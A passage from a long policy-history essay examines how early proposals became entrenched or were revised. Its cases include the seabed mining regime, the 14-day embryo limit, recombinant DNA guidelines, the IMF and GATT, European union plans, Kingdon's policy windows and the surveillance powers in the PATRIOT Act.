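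By 1990 it was clear that the convention might come into force with hardly any rich countries in it. The UN secretary-general began informal talks, which led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* in July 1994. In it, governments cited "a growing reliance on market principles" as a reason for re-evaluating the rules, and they told the Authority to take account of the "prolonged delay" in commercial mining. The agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. It also freed member states from paying for the Enterprise's first mine and reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the country with the largest economy, if that country joined.

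The convention's drafters deliberately made it hard to amend, because it was a package of compromises and they didn't want states to undo them one by one. So in 1994 governments left the text of Part XI in place and wrote a separate agreement that overrides it wherever the two conflict. Any state that joined the convention afterwards accepted the new terms automatically. States that had already ratified could sign under a procedure that bound them after twelve months unless they objected. The convention took effect on 16 November 1994, and the new rules applied provisionally from the same day. They became definitive in July 1996, according to vLex's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*.

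The original mining terms never governed a mine. This is strong evidence that a detailed early treaty can be undone. But these terms were easier to undo because there was no mining industry yet. No company had built its business on the production limits, and developing countries gave up benefits they had never received.

The early text still did some damage. The 1994 agreement met most of the American objections, but the US Senate has never approved the convention, and some senators who oppose it still object to the Authority. A bad first draft can put off a country whose membership matters, and correcting it later may not persuade that country to join.

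This has become important since April 2025, when President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up permits for mining in international waters. NOAA relies on a 1980 US law, passed while the convention was still being negotiated. Its spokeswoman told Alberts and Alegría that deep-seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, provided that miners show reasonable regard for other states. Countries in the convention hold that only the Authority can grant mining rights, and a lawyer they interviewed called the American position "a direct affront to multilateral ocean governance".

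Alberts and Alegría looked at the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where interest is greatest. In this zone, the areas that companies have applied for or received from the United States equal about half the area the Authority has designated for mining. Some overlap with the Authority's contracts, and others with areas it has set aside for developing countries. Most of the applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years.

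The applicant furthest along is the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. NOAA has certified one of its exploration applications, and conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, alleging that the agency had withheld the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Another application covers commercial mining as well, and a decision on it is expected in mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

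That decision would not yet allow mining. NOAA will decide only whether to certify the application, and would then prepare an environmental review and invite more comments, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company is still working on its commercial collection system. Even so, a NOAA official has promised a first commercial permit within twelve months, van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a newsletter that favours mining. Companies that rely on an American permit also face mounting legal risks, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

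People who support the Authority can argue that Pardo correctly predicted a scramble but expected it too early, and that if he had waited until mining was close, there would now be no institution for other countries to defend and no areas reserved for poorer ones. Forty-six countries want to slow or stop the industry because mining could damage marine life and the rules for commercial mining are unfinished, and the Authority gives them somewhere to press for that. But the Authority probably deserves little credit for the decades without a scramble. American companies could have applied to mine under the 1980 law at any time, and none started commercial production. High costs seem to have protected the seabed better than Part XI did, though doubts about who could legally own the metal must have discouraged some investors.

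### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In July 1978 an Englishwoman, Lesley Brown, gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory. In May 1979 an Ethics Advisory Board told the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare that research with embryos created this way could be acceptable under several conditions. One was that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, around the time when an embryo in the womb has finished implanting.

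Researchers could then keep human embryos alive for about a week, so the limit forbade something nobody knew how to do.

The US government did not act on the report. It let the board lapse in 1980. Federal rules required the board's approval before the government could fund IVF research, so the government funded none for more than a decade. In 1983, the proposal would have seemed forgotten.

Britain adopted the limit instead. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and embryo research. Its report of July 1984 recommended 14 days, but for a different biological reason. At about day 15 a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body's main axis will be. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to think of it as one individual. The committee could have used the streak itself as the limit, but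 preferred a number of days because anyone can count them. It is hard to tell how much the American figure influenced the choice, since the biology pointed to roughly the same day.

The 14-day limit was far from certain to become law. In 1985 the House of Commons gave strong initial support to a bill by Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. Scientists and patients' groups spent the next several years arguing for research. In 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to permit it, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to keep an embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. At least a dozen countries now have the limit in law, and others apply it through guidelines for scientists.

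For decades the limit did not restrict researchers' work. That changed in May 2016, when teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York reported keeping human embryos developing for 12 to 13 days. Both teams stopped their experiments because of the limit.

Several bodies have since moved to loosen the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped prohibiting work past 14 days, but asked for public discussion in each country before anyone went ahead. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, did the same in November 2024. In both countries, only an act of parliament can change the limit.

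The scientific case for 28 days is that the body's basic plan forms in the third and fourth weeks, when many birth defects and some miscarriages begin. Scientists have little other material from this period, because most women don't yet know they are pregnant, and tissue from terminations only becomes available later.

Defenders of the 14-day limit answer that new techniques don't affect the reasons for it, since the primitive streak still appears at the same time. If an embryo deserved protection from day 15 in 1984, they argue, it deserves the same protection now that scientists can grow embryos to day 15. Many people accepted embryo research because they were promised a firm boundary, and defenders also worry that moving it as soon as it starts to restrict research would make any new boundary harder to trust. Warnock was wary of reopening the question after 2016 because it would give opponents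 of all embryo research another chance to stop it.

That last argument is somewhat suspect, because a rule that people keep for fear of what might happen if they discussed it is at least partly entrenched, whatever its merits. But parliament has been able to act. It amended the 1990 act substantially in 2008 and allowed a new technique for preventing mitochondrial disease in 2015, and both times it left the 14-day limit alone. The most likely explanation is that most members still agreed with the limit or saw no reason to change it.

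The committee also didn't foresee that scientists would build structures resembling embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 researchers published models with many features of a 14-day embryo. British law generally doesn't count these models as embryos, so the 14-day limit didn't stop or guide the work, and scientists drew up a voluntary code for it in 2024.

### Recombinant DNA: strict rules, quickly relaxed

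In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but colleagues persuaded him to hold off. By the end of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a much easier method that many laboratories could soon use.

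Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. About 140 people, most of them scientists, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They had almost no evidence of harm, only a plausible fear that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes, toxins or antibiotic resistance.

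The meeting recommended matching precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These precautions included sealed cabinets, filtered air, and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach, with four levels of laboratory containment and a list of prohibited experiments. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, but those researchers made up most of the field.

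The feared dangers didn't materialise. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. In results published in 1979, the virus was far less infectious this way than on its own. The 1976 guidelines required the highest level of laboratory containment for this work, which slowed the research that showed they were too strict.

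The NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, two and a half years after issuing them. Further changes by 1982 freed most experiments from federal review. Two prominent scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee rejected the proposal. A much-amended version of the guidelines is still in force.

The changes were fast because the director of NIH could amend the guidelines without legislation, after taking advice and inviting public comment. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. If one of those bills had passed and fixed the 1976 containment levels in law, each relaxation would have needed a majority in both houses, when politicians had little to gain by voting to make gene-splicing easier.

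Some of the scientists involved came to think the exercise was a mistake, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and later argued that it had delayed useful research over an imaginary danger. Others criticised it from the opposite direction, because the organisers had left biological weapons and the wider ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda, and because scientists had largely written and then loosened the rules for their own work. Watson's complaint relies on hindsight. Nobody knew in 1975 that the bacteria were harmless, and finding out was worth a delay of a few years. The complaint about scientists setting their own rules has more force. People who can easily revise their own rules will change those that are wrong, but they may also change those that are merely inconvenient, and in this case the evidence happened to favour what most of the scientists wanted.

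### Which of these rules are entrenched?

| Rule | Forecast or assumption | How it turned out | How the rule can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on claiming territory in space, 1967 | States would race to claim the Moon | None has tried, though mining may revive the issue | Majority of parties, binding those that accept | Still useful, scope disputed |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Mining would one day need a shared regime | Leading space powers chose national laws | Amendment much as in the 1967 treaty | In force, but with few parties |
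| Part XI on seabed mining, 1982 | Commercial mining was close | It has still not begun | Very hard by formal amendment, so states wrote a separate agreement | Revised in 1994, authority now disputed |
| 14-day limit, 1979 and 1984 | An embryo's status changes at about two weeks | Biology unchanged, but the limit began to bind in 2016 | Act of parliament in Britain | Disputed |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Altered bacteria might spread disease | Risk much lower than feared | Decision by the NIH director | Revised from 1979 |

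None of the five is a clear case of entrenchment, though the 14-day limit comes closest. It is in criminal law, the regulator that enforces it wants it changed, and politicians have little to gain from reopening the subject. But informed people disagree on the moral question of whether the limit still serves its purpose, and no government has yet tried and failed to change it in parliament.

The seabed and recombinant DNA cases are clearer, because the people who wrote those rules made predictions that turned out to be false. The responsible bodies then changed both sets of rules, even though the seabed treaty was designed to resist amendment. It took twelve years to correct the treaty and less than three to correct the DNA guidelines. The same might not happen elsewhere. A thriving seabed industry with sites protected by the production limits would have fought to keep those limits, as the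 holders of the Security Council veto have fought to keep their veto.

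## Who has to back a proposal for it to last?

Rules last longer when somebody with power wants to keep them. Governments could drop the original rules for seabed mining partly because no industry depended on them. But one powerful sponsor isn't always enough, since the Baruch Plan failed even though the United States backed it.

A proposal might last if it is adopted by an institution that can put it into law, pay people to run it and make it hard to repeal. It might also last if it is backed by an early coalition, a small group that starts without waiting for everyone else and lets others join later on its terms. Three pairs of plans, for world trade, money and European union, offer a rough test, because the plans in each pair had similar aims but very different outcomes.

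### How adoption makes a proposal costly to remove

Opponents of a proposal can win by doing nothing until it becomes law. After that, they have to organise a repeal, and the law can survive without further action from its supporters.

Repeal then becomes harder, as it did for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. The fund began as a legal text. Negotiators from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944 to design rules and institutions for the postwar economy (Obstfeld 2024). Governments then passed laws at home to join. Abolishing the fund would have meant undoing a treaty and legislation in dozens of countries.

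The fund then hired staff. It pays them mainly from its loan income, so no parliament votes on its budget each year. Its economists have careers and pensions to protect, and they often know more about a crisis than the officials who supervise them.

Governments and private lenders have made plans that rely on the IMF. Governments in financial trouble expect to be able to borrow from it, and lenders often wait for an IMF programme before they renegotiate a country's debts. Anyone who wanted to close the fund would have to tell them what would replace it.

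Changing the fund's founding treaty also requires the approval of three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any amendment alone. In the 1970s, when the American share was shrinking, governments raised the threshold from 80% to 85%. In December 2010 the fund's governors approved a reform that gave more votes to countries such as China and India. The reform could not take effect until Congress agreed, which took five years.

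Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, looked for the same forces in a sample of 150 international organisations. Only staff size predicted which organisations would die without a successor, and those with more than 50 permanent employees were less likely to do so. New bodies were more likely to replace organisations that had weak powers or whose members disagreed a lot.

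They also expected flexible treaties to help organisations survive shocks. They counted amendment procedures, withdrawal clauses, vague mandates and majority voting as flexibility, and found that it had no effect on survival. This is mildly good news for anyone who worries about entrenchment, because making a text easier to amend doesn't seem to shorten the life of the organisation that runs it.

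The result on staff is harder to interpret. Large staffs may help organisations survive, or powerful states may give large staffs to the organisations they already want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra leave this open. Staff records are also worst for organisations that ended. Where nothing in the literature suggested a large staff, Debre and Dijkstra recorded the organisation as small, which could exaggerate the link between having a small staff and ending.

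High costs don't make removal impossible, either. Britain left the European Union in 2020, although the political scientist Paul Pierson, quoted by Debre and Dijkstra, wrote in 1996 that the cost of leaving had made exit "virtually unthinkable" for members.

### How an early coalition sets the terms

A plan that needs everyone's agreement gives each country a veto. An early coalition avoids this by starting with the few countries that already agree. They write rules that suit themselves and begin exchanging benefits that outsiders don't get. As more countries join, the rest lose more by staying out, and latecomers accept rules they would have opposed as founders.

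Suppose joining a trade agreement is worth $1 billion a year to a country for each existing member, and following the agreement's rules would cost the country $5 billion a year. The country will stay out while there are four members and join once there are six. If it had been a founder, it might have bargained the cost down to $3 billion. By the time it applies, the members have little reason to renegotiate the rules, because the agreement already works without the country.

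Starting with a small group only works if the founders can produce the benefit by themselves and keep it from outsiders. Countries can cut tariffs for one another and keep the old tariffs on everyone else's exports. A group without the Soviet Union could not have controlled Soviet atomic weapons, so the Baruch Plan could not have started this way.

Small groups are also fragile. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later *What Kills International Organizations?*, international organisations are more likely to end if they are young, have few members or lack a central structure. Early coalitions are usually young and small, and often lack a central structure too. The famous early coalitions are those that grew before a shock arrived.

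### Two plans for world trade

According to Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, Cordell Hull made the first concrete proposal for a world trade body in 1916. Hull was then a US congressman and later, as secretary of state, oversaw early work on the UN Charter. He thought trade barriers led to war and wanted a permanent congress to reduce them, but he had no clear idea how it would work. James Meade, an economist in the wartime British government, supplied a much more detailed scheme. By the end of 1945, the American and British governments had agreed on proposals for an International Trade Organization (ITO).

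The plan changed as more countries joined the talks. Eighteen attended a meeting in London in 1946, and 56 attended the final conference, which opened in Havana in November 1947. Most of the 56 considered themselves underdeveloped, and many wanted to protect new industries with import quotas. The American negotiators granted them exceptions to get an agreement, and 53 countries signed the final act in March 1948.

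These exceptions made the charter hard to sell in the United States. Supporters of free trade thought there were too many, protectionists feared the beginnings of a "superstate", and businesses complained that the charter did too little to protect their foreign investments. Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, argued to a private audience that the charter was "very one-sided" in America's favour, because it would stop other countries from doing things that the United States didn't do anyway. He couldn't make this argument in public, since the other countries had to ratify the charter too.

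Most of the countries that signed the Havana Charter were waiting to see what the United States would do. The charter's main supporters in the State Department had left the government after the Havana conference, and Dean Acheson, who became secretary of state in 1949, cared less about it. The Korean War then took up Congress's time. In December 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would stop seeking ratification.

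Meanwhile, a smaller group of 15 countries had begun talks in December 1945 to cut tariffs quickly, without waiting for the ITO (WTO, *The GATT years*). The group had grown to 23 by October 1947, when it signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its members exchanged 45,000 tariff concessions, covering about a fifth of world trade. They added some of the ITO's draft trade rules so that nobody could cancel out a tariff cut by other means, such as a new quota.

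Governments expected GATT to be temporary. They applied it through a "Protocol of Provisional Application", which let them keep existing laws that conflicted with many of its rules. This arrangement lasted 47 years, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT in 1995.

The US government backed both the ITO and GATT, but how each had to be adopted explains much of the difference in their outcomes. A 1934 law, which Congress kept renewing, already allowed the president to trade American tariff cuts for foreign ones, so the administration could join GATT without asking Congress again. Joining the ITO required a new vote in Congress.

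GATT also fits the pattern of an early coalition. Countries that joined later had to offer tariff cuts under rules the founders had written, and by the end of 1994 GATT had 128 members. But poorer countries had little reason to join early, because in the 1950s GATT concentrated on industrial goods, which few of them exported. Critics called it a "rich men's club". The ITO might have attracted poorer countries sooner.

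The comparison is imperfect because GATT required much less. The ITO charter covered employment, commodity prices, investment and business monopolies as well as trade barriers. The two plans also affected each other. By 1950 American exporters already had the tariff cuts they most wanted, which probably gave them less reason to fight for the ITO. GATT's success may therefore have helped to defeat the ITO, which it was meant to serve. GATT's rules came from the ITO draft, so the ITO counts as a partial survival.

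GATT's members later used the same method to change GATT. In the 1970s, when they could not all agree on new rules against trade barriers other than tariffs, a minority of members, mostly industrial countries, signed separate "codes" on subjects such as government purchasing. Several of these codes later became binding on every WTO member. Countries were under pressure to accept this because the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT once the WTO existed, so a country that rejected the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. An early coalition can therefore help replace old rules as well as entrench new ones.

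### Two plans for money

When a country buys more from abroad than it sells, it eventually runs short of foreign money. Under the gold standard, governments usually responded by slowing their own economies until imports fell, which put people out of work. During the Second World War, John Maynard Keynes at the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury each designed an institution to make this unnecessary.

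Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union, in effect a bank for central banks. Countries would settle their trade in a new currency, bancor. A country that imported more than it exported could run an overdraft up to a limit, and one that exported more than it imported would build up a credit. The union would charge both for large balances, because Keynes thought countries with surpluses should share the work of correcting trade imbalances. White's Stabilization Fund would hold gold and national currencies that its members paid in. A country short of dollars could buy some from the fund with its own currency.

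The main difference was how much a successful exporter might have to lend. Suppose ten countries can each overdraw by $1 billion and an eleventh sells to all of them. In the Clearing Union, the eleventh could end up holding $10 billion in bancor. If it had instead paid $2 billion into White's fund, its obligation would end once the fund had handed out that money. Everyone expected the United States to be the main exporter after the war and Britain to be one of the main borrowers.

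Ikenberry (1992), in *A World Economy Restored*, puts the Clearing Union at $25–30 billion. White's fund would have had about $5 billion. In September 1943, Keynes's side made the decisive British concession by giving up the idea that creditors should have unlimited liability. The talks produced the IMF, which had $8.8 billion from its members and no bancor, and left most of the burden of adjustment with countries in deficit. Britain did win more freedom for members to change their exchange rates.

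Keynes's and White's plans each had a finance ministry behind them, so official sponsorship can't explain why White's did better. The United States had most of the money, and its Congress had to approve the spending. White thought Congress would never ratify a system without the dollar at its centre, and according to a book review published by the IMF, he was probably right. But American strength may not be the only reason. *Why White, Not Keynes?* (2002) also credits White's opinions, since he was more committed than Keynes to dealing with all countries on the same terms and gave monetary discipline a higher priority.

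Some of Keynes's ideas reached the final treaty in a weaker form. One clause allowed the fund to declare a currency scarce, which let other members restrict their purchases from the country that issued it. The clause would have put some pressure on a country with a large surplus, but the fund has never used it. In 1969 governments created a reserve asset, the Special Drawing Right, which resembles bancor but plays a much smaller part in world finance than Keynes planned for bancor.

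White's victory was also less permanent than the survival of the IMF suggests, because the fund has lasted much longer than the exchange-rate rule it was set up to run. Members had promised to keep their exchange rates stable and change them only under the fund's supervision. That system broke down between 1971 and 1973, after President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and an amendment in 1978 made floating rates legal. The fund kept its staff and turned increasingly to lending in debt crises.

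### Whether the experts mattered

The British and American governments had started far apart. In the summer of 1941 the State Department wanted Britain to give up its system of lower tariffs within the empire. Keynes told Acheson, then an assistant secretary, that this would impose "an ironclad formula from the Nineteenth Century". After the trade talks stalled, officials at the two treasuries moved the discussion to money, where economists on both sides already agreed on much. They wanted stable currencies that people could freely exchange, a fund to help countries through shortages, and enough freedom for governments to pursue full employment.

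Political scientists call a network of this kind an epistemic community. Peter Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992) to a collection of case studies, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They gain influence when a question is so technical or unfamiliar that officials don't know what their own country's interests are. Officials ask them for advice, some of them take government jobs, and their views persist in the institutions they help to build.

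Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, describes how specialists in the 1980s persuaded governments to include services such as banking in trade talks, although governments had not previously thought of services as trade. She also counts the economists behind Bretton Woods as an influential epistemic community, or group of specialists. She suggests that the more united such a group is, the more it will influence policy.

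Ikenberry, whose study she cites, is more cautious. He writes that they "did not fully constitute an epistemic community", because governments had brought them together for the negotiations and because their shared ideas were closer to a general outlook than to a scientific theory. He thinks politicians listened mainly because the ideas solved a political problem. Free traders saw a commitment to open markets in the Bretton Woods agreement, while economic planners saw a way to protect jobs. With the ITO charter, each side in the United States focused instead on the parts it disliked.

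One objection is that powerful states adopt the expert advice that suits them. The American bankers' experts also had plans, but nobody in the Roosevelt administration wanted to hear them. Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, distrusted bankers and had recruited economists who sympathised with Roosevelt's domestic reforms. If politicians choose advisers who already agree with them, the advisers' agreement explains very little.

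Ikenberry accepts that his argument would fail if leaders had already decided what they wanted and hired experts to fill in the details, or if they would have reached much the same settlement without the experts. Morgenthau's hiring is some evidence for the first possibility. But Keynesians came to fill important posts in his department even though he disliked their views on government spending. The American government also had no single view for the experts to serve, since the State Department wanted something much closer to nineteenth-century free trade.

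The details of the settlement suggest that both explanations are partly right. Keynes lost on the creditor's liability, which could have cost the United States many billions of dollars, but got some of what he wanted on exchange rates, where American money was not at stake. American power seems to have ruled out some designs, and the experts then had real influence over which of the remaining ones governments chose. Haas similarly concedes that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert networks.

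A network of experts inside several governments is useful to someone drafting an early proposal, but hard to arrange. White and Keynes worked in their countries' treasuries and had spent years arguing with colleagues there. An outsider with an equally good plan would have had to persuade one of them first.

### Two plans for European union

In September 1929 Aristide Briand, the French prime minister and foreign minister, told the League of Nations that the peoples of Europe should have some kind of federal link. The League's other European members asked him to put his idea in writing. His memorandum of May 1930 went to 26 governments. In it he proposed a regular conference, a permanent committee and a small secretariat, and promised that members would keep their full sovereignty.

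Almost every government praised the aim of Briand's proposed union but attached conditions. Britain feared that the union would weaken the League and British ties with the Commonwealth. Germany wanted to revise the peace treaties first, and Italy wanted disarmament. The League set up a commission to study the idea, but the commission achieved little. By then the Depression had begun, Briand's German partner Gustav Stresemann had died, and the Nazis had won 107 seats in the German parliament.

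Twenty years later another French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, tried something much narrower. On 9 May 1950 he proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common High Authority that could make binding decisions. Jean Monnet, a French planning official, had drafted the text in secret with a few colleagues. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, approved the plan on the day Schuman announced it. Other countries could join if they first accepted the principle of a binding authority. Britain refused, but Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg accepted, and they signed a treaty with France and West Germany in April 1951.

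Briand had invited every government to comment on a plan that none of them urgently needed. Schuman needed only one other government to start, and he negotiated only with those that accepted his central idea. The High Authority, which started work in 1952, soon had features that make institutions hard to remove. It had its own staff, and a levy on coal and steel producers freed it from relying on annual contributions from governments.

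The six went on to found the European Economic Community. Britain stayed out at first, then applied to join in 1961, but France vetoed its application in 1963 and again in 1967. By the time Britain joined in 1973, the six had settled a farm policy and a budget system that suited it badly. In 1970, just as membership talks were opening with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway, the six also agreed that members' boats could fish in each other's waters. All four applicants had valuable fishing grounds. Norwegians voted against joining in 1972, partly because of this rule, while the other three countries joined.

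The European Community's farm policy is a better example of entrenchment than most of the usual ones. The six founding members designed it while many Europeans still remembered food shortages, and it guaranteed farmers high prices. By the 1980s it was producing large surpluses of butter, grain and wine and taking up well over half of the Community's budget. Farmers had borrowed and invested expecting the prices to continue, and governments with many farmers resisted cuts. The members did not substantially reform the policy until 1992.

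The Schuman plan's small coalition alone can't explain its success, because so much had changed between 1930 and 1950. Germany had lost a war, and its government wanted to escape Allied controls on its industry. France feared a revival of German steel and needed German coal. The United States was paying for much of Europe's recovery and pressing for integration, and western governments had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. Briand might have failed in 1930 even with a narrow plan and five willing partners.

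### When backing isn't enough

The six countries behind the coal and steel treaty later failed to create a shared army, which suggests that their backing alone doesn't explain the Schuman plan's success. In October 1950 the French government proposed a European army, again with Monnet's help. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had ratified it by the summer of 1954, but in August the French parliament refused to continue debating it, and the project was abandoned. The six had some practice at working together by then, but an army affected sovereignty much more than steel did, and many French politicians could not accept German soldiers so soon after the war.

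The ITO and the European Defence Community each failed in the legislature of the country that had done most to promote it. A president or foreign minister can sponsor a plan without having the authority to adopt it, and even many foreign signatures don't make up for this. It is therefore most useful to ask whether an early proposal's supporters include everyone who can stop it, starting with those at home.

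Governments can avoid some approvals by proposing less. GATT lasted partly because its founders avoided the approvals that a permanent organisation would have required. Members could legally withdraw from the provisional protocol on sixty days' notice, but it had no expiry date, and once the ITO had failed, there was nothing to replace it. By contrast, the coal and steel treaty, which governments meant to be taken seriously from the start, expired in 2002 after the fifty years written into it.

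GATT's formal arrangements stayed makeshift throughout. Its staff officially belonged to an interim commission that governments had set up in 1948 to prepare for the ITO. More than forty years after the ITO failed, the UN yearbook still covered the commission and GATT in a single chapter, *Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization (ICITO) and the General Agreement* (United Nations, 1991).

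Some of the temporary exceptions lasted longer than GATT. The Jones Act, a US law of 1920, requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be built in the United States. The provisional protocol let the United States keep this law in 1947, while countries waited for the ITO. When negotiators replaced GATT, American shipbuilders and their supporters in Congress still wanted the protection, so the negotiators wrote an exemption for the law into the new agreement, where it remains.

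## Does the first proposal win when there are few rivals?

The founders of GATT took many of their trade rules from the draft ITO charter, partly because it was already written. Some people think something similar happens whenever officials have little time to invent a policy, as in a crisis, so they take a plan that already exists. If only one exists, it could become law even if it is weak.

The first proposal wins in a crisis only if the crisis makes officials want a new policy, they know about the proposal, and nobody can produce a better one in time.

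### Ideas lying around

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the argument in a 1982 preface to his book *Capitalism and Freedom*. He thought that only a crisis produces real change, and that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as developing alternatives and keeping them available until politicians needed them. Cory Doctorow calls Friedman a monster but agrees with him about this in Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023). *The Tide in the Affairs of Men* (Friedman and Friedman, 1989) describes a slower process, in which intellectual opinion changes first and policy follows decades later.

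Friedman's own campaign for floating exchange rates is a mixed example. He published his case for them in 1953, when most governments were committed to the fixed rates agreed at Bretton Woods, and twenty years later the main currencies were floating. But when the Bretton Woods rates collapsed in August 1971, governments negotiated new fixed rates that December, and let their currencies float only after those had failed too. Friedman's work probably made floating easier to accept, but by 1973 governments had few other options.

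### How problems and proposals meet

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* reports that Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mainly on health and transport.

Kingdon describes three "streams" that usually develop separately. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with. In the second, specialists work on proposals. The third is politics, including elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes officials receptive. A proposal is most likely to be adopted if somebody brings all three streams together before the window closes.

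Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They often have a solution before they have a problem. In one of his examples, supporters of urban public transport first offered it as a cure for traffic congestion, then for air pollution, and then for energy shortages. Having a solution ready is useful because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, politicians' attention can shift suddenly to a problem, faster than anyone can work out what to do about it.

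Most proposals never get that far, because specialists stop taking them seriously. Kingdon gives five criteria that help one survive:

1. It is technically feasible.
2. It fits the values of the specialists in the field.
3. Its cost is tolerable.
4. The public will probably accept it.
5. Elected politicians are reasonably likely to be receptive.

Keynes's Clearing Union, for example, did well on the first two but failed on cost, at least in Washington.

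Kingdon's list does not include being first. He compares specialists' discussions to the "primeval soup" in which molecules combined before there was life. In the extracts reproduced in University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he writes that the soup changes less through wholly new ideas than through new combinations of old ones. Specialists put forward a proposal, amend it after criticism and put it forward again, which gradually gets people used to it. In his model, therefore, proposals do better if they are ready and familiar when the window opens. An early start gives a proposal more time to become familiar, but an improved version that arrives later could easily overtake it.

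Later researchers have qualified the model, and *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews their work. Thomas Birkland found that whether a disaster opens a window depends largely on whether its causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to respond. Nicole Herweg and colleagues distinguish the window for getting a subject onto the agenda from the window for making a decision, when vetoes and party numbers matter more.

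Critics also complain that the model is too flexible to test. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a window that explains it. A fair test has to include proposals that were ready when a window opened and still failed.

### Surveillance powers before and after 11 September

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Congress could move this quickly partly because much of the text had been written before the attacks.

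After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, President Clinton asked for wider powers to tap phones and obtain records. Congress passed an antiterrorism law a year later, with bipartisan support according to The Intercept, but left out most of the surveillance powers. The law's most important provisions put limits on federal judges' power to review prisoners' convictions, limits that many Republicans had wanted for years. Conservatives who distrusted federal agents after deadly sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco had joined civil liberties groups in opposing the surveillance powers. Senator Joe Biden tried to put wiretap powers back, but the Senate voted him down. Clinton asked again in the summer of 1996, after a bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics, and Congress refused.

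In 1996, then, a crisis, a ready proposal and a president's support were not enough. Five of the powers came back in 2001:

| Power | What happened before 2001 | What the PATRIOT Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps for terrorism crimes | Congress left it out of the 1996 law | Section 201 added these crimes to the list for which a judge can authorise a wiretap |
| Searches without immediate notice to the owner | Senators put it in a 1999 bill on methamphetamine, and Congress dropped it in 2000 | Section 213 allowed it for any federal crime |
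| Roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone | Congress refused looser rules for criminal cases in 1996 and passed them in 1998 | Section 206 extended roving wiretaps to intelligence investigations |
| Records of numbers dialled, for intelligence investigations | Congress refused in 1996 and passed a narrow version in 1998 | Section 214 loosened the conditions |
| Business records, for intelligence investigations | Congress refused in 1996 and in 1998 covered four kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms | Section 215 covered "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard of proof |

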